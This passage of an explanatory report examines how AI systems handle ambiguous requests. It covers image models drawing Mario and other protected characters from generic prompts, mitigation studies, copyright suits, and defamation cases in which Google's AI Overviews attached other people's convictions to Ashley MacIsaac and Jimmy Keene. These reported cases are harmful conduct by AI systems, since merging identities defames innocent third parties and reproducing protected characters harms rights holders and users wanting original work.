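Most of these prompts describe their characters much more fully than "a video game plumber" describes Mario. The results show that a model can produce a famous character without being given the name, but not how often it does so from a short, innocent request. The evidence on how often that happens is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* describes a user who asked for concept art of a plumber exploring pipes full of treasure. The plumber in the first picture had little in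 common with Mario except a red cap. When the user asked for the character to look into the camera, the model drew a perfect copy of Mario.

### Image models in 2026

Newer models still have this problem. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 widely used image models in March 2026 for Sony, which owns famous characters itself. Their 1,809 prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. On average, prompts that named the subject produced something recognisable about 50% of the time, compared with 27% to 28% for descriptions without the name.

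Prompts about more famous subjects produced a recognisable image 1.7 times as often as prompts about less famous ones, but the models refused them only 1.2 times as often. Hoag and colleagues warn that the 1.7 figure may be too high, because the model that checked the images was more likely to recognise famous subjects.

Keeping studio artwork out of the training data may not be enough to prevent this. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the image model CommonCanvas-XL-C drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man when a prompt named them, even though it was trained only on photographs that their owners had released under Creative Commons licences. People take and share photographs of costumes and toys, so a model can learn what a famous character looks like without being trained on studio artwork.

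### The calculation for the plumber

Suppose half the people who want a picture of a video game plumber want Mario and half want an original character. They can write "Mario" (cost 0), "a video game plumber" (cost 0.5), or a phrase that rules Mario out, such as "a video game plumber who isn't Mario" (cost 1.5). Let α be 1, as in the main calculation for Paris.

A literal listener is certain what is meant after hearing "Mario" or the phrase that excludes him, but after hearing the description considers Mario and an original plumber equally likely. The speaker's weights are therefore 1 for "Mario", 0.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.303 for the description and e^(−1.5) = 0.223 for the exclusion. Someone who wants Mario chooses between the name and the description, and writes the description with probability 0.303 / (1 + 0.303) = 0.233. Someone who wants an original plumber chooses between the description and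 the exclusion, and writes the description with probability 0.303 / (0.303 + 0.223) = 0.576.

Because the two groups are the same size, the probability that the description means Mario is

0.233 / (0.233 + 0.576) = 0.29

Of 1,000 such people, 500 want Mario but only about 116 of them write the description. About 288 of the other 500 do.

When a user writes the description instead of "Mario", the omission is evidence that they don't mean the famous character, because his short name fits nobody else in the example. This differs from the "Paris" case, where leaving out "Texas" was evidence that the user meant the famous city.

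The result changes if the user can't recall the name. Everyone who wants Mario then writes the description, because they have no other way to ask for him, and the probability of Mario becomes 1 / (1 + 0.576), or 0.63. If some people remember the name and others don't, Mario is the better guess only if at least about 45% of those who want him have forgotten his name. That seems unlikely for Mario but more plausible for a minor character from an old cartoon, so forgetting is a weaker reason to draw the most famous characters than obscure ones.

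The figures also depend on how many people want Mario in the first place.

| Share who want Mario | Probability of Mario if they can name him | Probability of Mario if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

When Mario's share is 0.9, the description makes him slightly more likely, even when users can name him. In the equations, people who want an original plumber expect the listener to think of Mario, so most of them explicitly rule him out. With these parameter values, the description makes Mario less likely only when his share is below about 0.82.

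The equations assume that 35% of the people who want Mario describe him instead of typing his name, which is hard to believe. This weakens the objection, even though far more people probably want pictures of Mario than of an unknown plumber. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people want Mario and only 2% of them write the description, while 60% of the other 100 do. Then 18 descriptions mean Mario and 60 don't, so the probability that a description means Mario is 0.23.

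A model's usual output could change those rates. If an image model always draws Mario for "a video game plumber", regular users who want someone else will learn to add "not Mario", and the phrase without that addition will come mostly from people who are happy to get him. A developer who then measured the rates would find that drawing Mario was usually right, partly because users had adapted to the model.

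### Hints and charades

Some readers think the famous character is what the words mean. The AI researcher Gary Marcus published examples of image models copying characters that the prompts hadn't named. A reader of his newsletter replied that there are no other Italian plumbers in video games, so anyone who asks for one is asking for Mario. Commenters on the forum Hacker News had a similar argument over a description that produced Indiana Jones. One commenter, MgB2, objected that the prompt left the model free to draw a woman, another period or a different hat. Another answered that just about anyone would have guessed Indiana Jones in a game of charades.

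Not everyone makes that guess. In fluidcruft's discussion on the same site, one reader had imagined a chubby cartoon character in tan safari gear. The comparison with charades also depends on players not being allowed to say the name, a rule that image models don't usually have. Under that rule, the right figure for Mario is 0.63, but it drops to 0.29 when users are free to type "Mario".

Some services do block requests that name a famous character. He et al. found that DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named the characters but still drew some of them from 60-word descriptions. In tests by Hoag et al., two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of prompts that named a character. A user of these services who wants Mario has to describe him, so a description is more likely to be a hint there than on other services. But the companies that run these services are also the ones that least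 want their models to act on such hints.

The risk of misspelling a name gives users another reason to describe the character instead. When He and colleagues changed one letter at random in each name, Playground drew only eight of the 50 characters, so a user who half remembers a name may have more success describing the character.

A longer description is stronger evidence that the user is hinting at a particular character. Suppose a user asks for a video game plumber with a moustache, blue overalls and a red cap with an M on it. If people describing Mario give those details 200 times as often as people inventing a plumber, the probability that the user means Mario rises from 0.29 to about 0.99. A system that treats every request that doesn't name a character the same way will therefore misread many of them.

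### Steering the model away

Luxi He and colleagues tried two remedies. In prompt rewriting, which OpenAI uses with DALL·E, a language model replaces the request with a longer and supposedly more generic one before the image model sees it. In negative prompting, the system gives the image model a list of things to avoid, such as the character's name or "red hat". With rewriting alone, Playground drew 14 characters instead of 30. The rewritten version of "Mario" still described a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, so it isn't surprising that many characters still appeared. Adding a negative prompt that contained the character's name and ten keywords reduced the number to about four.

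In those tests, users typed the character's name. He and colleagues also tested 60-word descriptions, which are closer to the plumber request. When they used the name as a negative prompt without rewriting the description, the number fell from 21 to about ten.

In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024), a method called PREGen adds another stage. A language model rewrites the request and then writes 20 variations of the result. The image model draws a picture for each, again with a negative prompt. The system measures how different each picture is from the other 19 on average:

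Originality of picture i = average distance between picture i and the others

It shows the user only the picture with the lowest score, which is the most typical of the set. If 20 prompts for "a mustachioed character" produce one Mario and 19 assorted men with mustaches, Mario is the outlier, so the user doesn't see him.

The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground drew in each study. The two studies used different models to recognise the characters, so comparisons are safest within a row.

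| Study and type of request | No remedy | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, name | 30.3 | 4.3 | Not tested |
| Chiba-Okabe and Su, name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Chiba-Okabe and Su, description of about 50 words | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

PREGen can fail if the typical picture is the famous character. When Chiba-Okabe and Su asked an image model for "an Italian plumber" without rewriting the prompt, the results tended to look like Mario, so picking the most typical one would have made a Mario lookalike more likely. The 20 rewritten variations are meant to prevent this by breaking up phrases closely tied to one character.

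Both studies also had to measure whether users still got what they wanted. He and colleagues scored each image on whether it showed the character's general type, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Their best combination raised Playground's score from 0.75 to 0.81 when users named a character, even though the model mostly stopped drawing that character. The measure suits users who would be happy with any cartoon mouse, but it doesn't show whether those who wanted Mickey were disappointed.

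Chiba-Okabe and Su added a stricter score, which compares the image with everything in the user's prompt. For the 50-word descriptions, the score fell from 0.82 with no remedy to 0.73 with rewriting and a negative prompt, and to 0.69 with PREGen. People who wanted an original character also get worse results, because their images lack some of the details they asked for and PREGen gives them the most ordinary of 20 designs.

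A more selective system would intervene only when a request is likely to produce a protected character. He and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 400 prompts resembled one, and it was right 95% of the time, wrongly flagging about 3% of the ordinary prompts. But half of the prompts were descriptions written to match a character, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would handle phrases as short as "a video game plumber".

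### The copyright cases

As of October 2026, the court in the main American case on the question had not decided whether an image service infringes copyright when a generic request produces a famous character. In that case, *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that Midjourney's image service produced Superman, Batman and the Flash from the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle". A subscriber who never mentioned Batman is harder to blame for his appearance. However, the complaint presents selected images and doesn't show how often such prompts give that result.

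The court has combined the case with an earlier one that Disney and Universal brought. Midjourney argues that training on images of copyrighted characters is fair use (Sizov, *Midjourney*, 2026). On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). Midjourney's request that the court reject the claim of contributory infringement (responsibility for infringement by others) was still pending. In a separate suit by artists against Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies, the judge has moved the next major hearing to September 29, 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026).

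A Chinese court has held an image service liable for generating the Japanese superhero Ultraman, as He and colleagues note. They warn that users who get a protected character from generic keywords may also be liable.

Chiba-Okabe and Su explain that copyright law gives strong protection to distinctive designs and little or none to elements that are standard in a genre. A plumber with overalls and a wrench is therefore much safer than one who also has the cap, colours and face of Nintendo's Mario. *InGuard* (2026), which tests filters for image models, makes a similar distinction. Its rules block Doraemon, a blue robot cat from Japanese comics, but allow "a round blue robot animal without ears".

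### What to draw

Drawing Mario gives the user the right picture if the description was a hint. It can also help someone who has forgotten his name, since they will recognise him immediately. But a user who wanted a new character, particularly for a game they are designing, gets nothing they can use. The same is true for everyone else who wants a new character and types the same words. Drawing Mario also affects Nintendo, which had no part in the exchange, by producing another unlicensed copy of its character.

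When a user briefly describes a plumber like Mario on a service that accepts character names, the model should usually draw an original plumber. It can add a line such as "I've drawn an original character. If you meant Nintendo's Mario, let me know." This gives the name to users who couldn't recall it. If the service doesn't draw Mario, the model should say so, or the user may try several more times with more detailed descriptions.

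There is less reason to ask first because a picture is quick to make and the user can see at a glance whether it is right. The probability that the user wants an original character is 0.71, and a mistake the user catches quickly has the earlier penalty of 0.4. Drawing an original character therefore has an expected penalty of 0.29 × 0.4, or about 0.12, compared with 0.15 for asking. Asking makes more sense before a long animation or a print run, or when names are blocked and the two readings are closer in probability.

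A set of four different original plumbers gives most users more to choose from than a set with one Mario and three originals, and the added line serves the users who wanted Mario. The mixed set would satisfy both kinds of user, but 71 of every 100 sets would include a Mario that the user didn't want, and the rights holder's objection would apply to every set.

Context can change whether the model should draw the famous character. "A video game plumber for my son's Nintendo party" is probably a request for Mario, and "a video game plumber for the game I'm making" is almost certainly not. The second user will notice if the picture shows Mario, but a user whose description happens to match a little-known character from another country's comics may publish the picture without realising that somebody owns the character. The service therefore has more reason to check the image itself in that case.

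## What wrong guesses and questions cost, and who pays

In the hotel example, a wrong guess had a loss of 1 and a question had a loss of 0.15, but the real losses vary a great deal from request to request. They also depend on who is counted. The calculations so far included only the user's losses, but some wrong answers mainly harm someone outside the conversation.

### Mistakes the user doesn't notice

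If a model assumes the wrong Paris without saying so, the user can usually tell, because an itinerary that includes the Eiffel Tower is obviously not for Paris, Texas. A short fact about a person is harder to check. Suppose a student reading a machine learning paper asks where Michael Jordan studied and gets the answer "the University of North Carolina". Nothing in the answer shows that it is about the basketball player, and the student doesn't know the right answer, so they may repeat the wrong one when they introduce the researcher at a seminar.

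Two courts have considered whether people check such answers, in cases about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the American judge Thomas Durkin, who wrote that many ordinary users would not read the page a summary cites unless they had a reason to doubt the summary. Munich Regional Court I (2026) reached a similar view and added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Both courts were describing a typical reader and had not measured how many people check.

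### Corrections that come too late

Even a user who notices the mistake may not be able to fix it easily. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user gave the model at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

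The researchers tested 15 models, ran every conversation ten times and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. Their headline figures are average scores of 90% when models got complete instructions and 65% when the instructions came in pieces. Averaged task by task, scores fell by 39%. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two models on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
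|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, repeating all earlier pieces each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece at a time, repeating everything at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The second row shows that splitting the instructions lost little information. Models struggled because they received the instructions over several turns. Laban and colleagues found that models made assumptions about missing details, offered full solutions too early and then relied too heavily on them when new details arrived. Results also became erratic, with an average gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. Two reasoning models did no better than the rest, and their longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

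These results make a wrong guess about a referent more harmful, but probably not for every request. The tasks had many requirements, and a new detail could change the whole solution. When the researchers tried translation, where a model can handle each new sentence separately, scores hardly changed. A user who writes "I meant the computer scientist" will probably get the right university, but one who corrects the city halfway through planning a two-week trip is more likely to get a plan that still assumes French train times. The 15 models are also old by now, and the simulated users eventually supplied every missing detail, which real users may not do.

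Suppose a correction counts as a loss of 0.4 to the user, as in the earlier calculation for stated assumptions, but a quarter of corrected conversations then go wrong and lose a further 1. The average loss rises to 0.65, and the probability of a correct guess needed to justify answering without asking rises from 0.625 to about 0.77. This assumes that asking first avoids the problem, which is only partly true. A question also spreads the request over two turns, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when an instruction came in just two pieces. But a question leaves no wrong itinerary in the conversation for the model to build on.

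Laban and colleagues advise users to gather everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation with it. An application could do this for them. When someone corrects "Paris" to "Paris, Texas", the application could put the full name into the original request and send it to the model in a new conversation.

### Agents that act on the wrong target

An agent that books rooms or edits files can do damage before anyone reads its answer. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks, classifies a gap as outcome-critical rather than benign if agents consistently fail without the missing information. This distinction is harder to apply when one candidate is famous. If an agent always books in France when someone asks for a room in Paris, omitting the country or state is harmless for a user who wants the French capital but critical for one who wants Paris, Texas.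 The agent completes a booking either way, so a check for completion alone would miss the mistake.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the information they ask for, success would rise by only 3.1 to 3.2 percentage points overall, and agents would use 3,300 to 5,000 fewer tokens. Asking which Paris the user means would not stop an agent from exceeding the budget, and the score for obeying the task's constraints is still only 30.1%.

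Clarification helped much less when the goal was ambiguous, as it is with most shared names, than when part of the goal was missing. Without clarification, agents succeeded 12.5 points less often with missing information than with ambiguous goals. With the estimated effect of clarification included, they succeeded 5 points more often. One likely reason is that an agent can guess the right reading of an ambiguous goal more easily than it can guess missing information. The estimates also varied a good deal with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, so the figures for one agent may not apply to another.

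A higher success rate also doesn't show how serious each failure is, and the seriousness of a wrong guess is what made it worth asking about the non-refundable room. Agents must also realise that they need to ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested five models in simulated environments with shortened or conflicting instructions. In some of the failures it examined, agents chose a different box from the one they chose with full instructions, and never asked for the missing sorting rule.

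### What a question costs

A question takes the user only a few seconds to read and answer, but its other effects may be worse. Some users leave instead of answering. If one in ten does so, and each loses as much as from a wrong answer, the average loss from asking in the hotel example rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and the assistant should answer without asking when its guess has a 0.75 probability of being right, instead of 0.85. For an agent working overnight, the main problem is delay. If it stops at midnight to ask which Bernoulli the user means, it may get no reply until morning, though it could meanwhile do any work that is the same for both.

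In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, questions left people more satisfied but less careful, so a service that judged its questions by satisfaction alone would miss that people had become less careful. That experiment concerned everyday decisions, though, and a question about an obvious referent would probably please fewer people.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 underspecified software tasks and concluded that a question is good only if its answer is likely to improve the result and the user is able to give it. Users can nearly always answer "Which Paris?" because they know where they want to go. They may not be able to answer "Do you mean Daniel or Jacob Bernoulli?" A student who has met the surname only in a formula can't choose between first names, so it is better to ask whether the formula was about fluids or probability, which the student could easily answer.

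### People who share a name with someone notorious

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that this was false, and that Google's AI summary had blended his biography with that of another man who appeared to have the same last name. The First Nation apologised and called it a case of mistaken identity caused by an AI error. Google said publicly only that its features sometimes misinterpret web content or miss context.

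MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. His statement of claim said that Google had not apologised or even admitted that the statements were untrue, according to the Canadian Press report carried by CKOM. He had earlier said that Google did apologise (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that a notice filed on July 29 ended the suit without giving a reason. No court ruled on anything in the case, so the evidence for confused identities, though good, comes only from journalists, the First Nation and MacIsaac.

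The cause is less clear in *Keene v. Google*, a case in federal court in Illinois. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later worked in prison as an FBI informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025, searches such as "Jimmy Keene net worth" returned AI Overviews with the claim that he was serving life without parole, in one instance for murdering three women. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that he says contained neither claim.

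The system may have attributed another man's sentence to Keene, perhaps Hall's, since accounts of the story discuss both men. No court has found that it did. If it did, appearing in the same story was enough to cause the error, even though the two men don't share a name. In September 2026 Durkin let Keene's claim proceed on three of the four overviews, including those two. At that stage a judge must accept the facts alleged in the complaint, so the ruling doesn't establish what Google published or why.

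Keene amended the complaint on October 14. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the amended complaint adds overviews from June to September 2026. One allegedly repeated the claim about a life sentence, and another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The second sounds more like an exaggeration of Keene's own past than a confusion with somebody else. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by October 15.

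A German court has ruled on a similar error, though only in preliminary proceedings. Two Munich publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews accused them of running subscription scams. In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I found that none of the pages linked in the overviews connected the publishers with the dubious companies in question, and ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the system had confused the publishers with those companies, and that Google was set to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the legal reasoning unusual, because the court treated the overview as Google's own statement and held Google directly liable.

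### The wrong person and the merged person

None of these errors is really a wrong guess about whom the user meant. A search for "Ashley MacIsaac" names the fiddler, and a question about Jimmy Keene's net worth names Keene. A system that chose the wrong MacIsaac could still have described that man accurately. According to the Globe and Mail, Google's summary instead attached the other man's convictions to the fiddler, so it was false whichever man the reader had in mind. Asking "Which MacIsaac?" would have helped only if the system could then keep the two men apart.

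Stating the assumption would have made things worse, because readers are less likely to doubt the false sentence "Ashley MacIsaac, the Cape Breton fiddler, was convicted of sexual assault" than the same sentence without the description. To avoid merging two people, a system should check its sources as it gathers them. Before it attaches a damaging fact to a person, it should compare details such as age, town and occupation to confirm that the source is about that person. The Munich court similarly said that Google could compare its overviews with the pages they drew on. By then, a later overview already included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business.

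Choosing the wrong person is a separate danger, and popularity bias makes it more likely. Suppose an employer asks about an applicant who shares a full name with a well-known fraudster, and 98% of requests with that name are about the fraudster. If a wrong answer causes the employer a loss of 1, the expected loss from answering is 0.02, and the assistant should answer. But if the employer believes the wrong answer, the applicant loses the job. Adding a loss of 30 for the applicant raises the expected loss to 0.02 × 31 = 0.62, about four times the loss from asking a question.

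Stating who the answer assumes the person is can prevent most of the mistakes here. If the answer gives the fraudster's age, city and date of conviction, most employers will see that it can't be the applicant. Suppose those details prevent 95% of the mistakes, and each correction carries the usual loss of 0.4. The expected loss then falls to about 0.04, so the assistant can answer without asking. An answer that says only that the person "has a conviction for fraud" gives the employer nothing to compare with the applicant's details.

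### Costs for each kind of request

A mistake about a short fact on a famous person does little harm but is hard to notice, so including a few identifying words in the answer is more useful than asking a question. In long tasks with many requirements, a late correction may not fully take effect, so a question is justified at a higher probability of the guess being right than the hotel example suggests. The assistant should still ask for confirmation before making payments or deleting anything. When an answer would say something damaging about a person, the assistant has to consider the harm to that person as well as to the user, and leave out any claim it can't tie to the right individual.

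These recommendations depend on how much harm wrong guesses and clarifying questions do, which developers could measure much better. A service could ask a clarifying question on a random sample of requests that it would normally answer directly, and record how many people reply, rephrase or leave. To learn how often mistakes go unnoticed, it could ask some users after an answer whom or what they meant and whether the answer seemed right. Repeating the test by Laban and colleagues with current models and a single wrong referent would give a better figure for corrections.

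Harm to people outside the conversation is the hardest to measure because the user believes the answer and the person it describes usually never sees it, so neither reports the error. MacIsaac learned of the summary only because the First Nation confronted him with it, and he worries about promoters who may have read it and never called. A developer could look for such errors directly by listing innocent people who share a name with a convicted criminal, asking its system about them, and counting how often the answers include a conviction.
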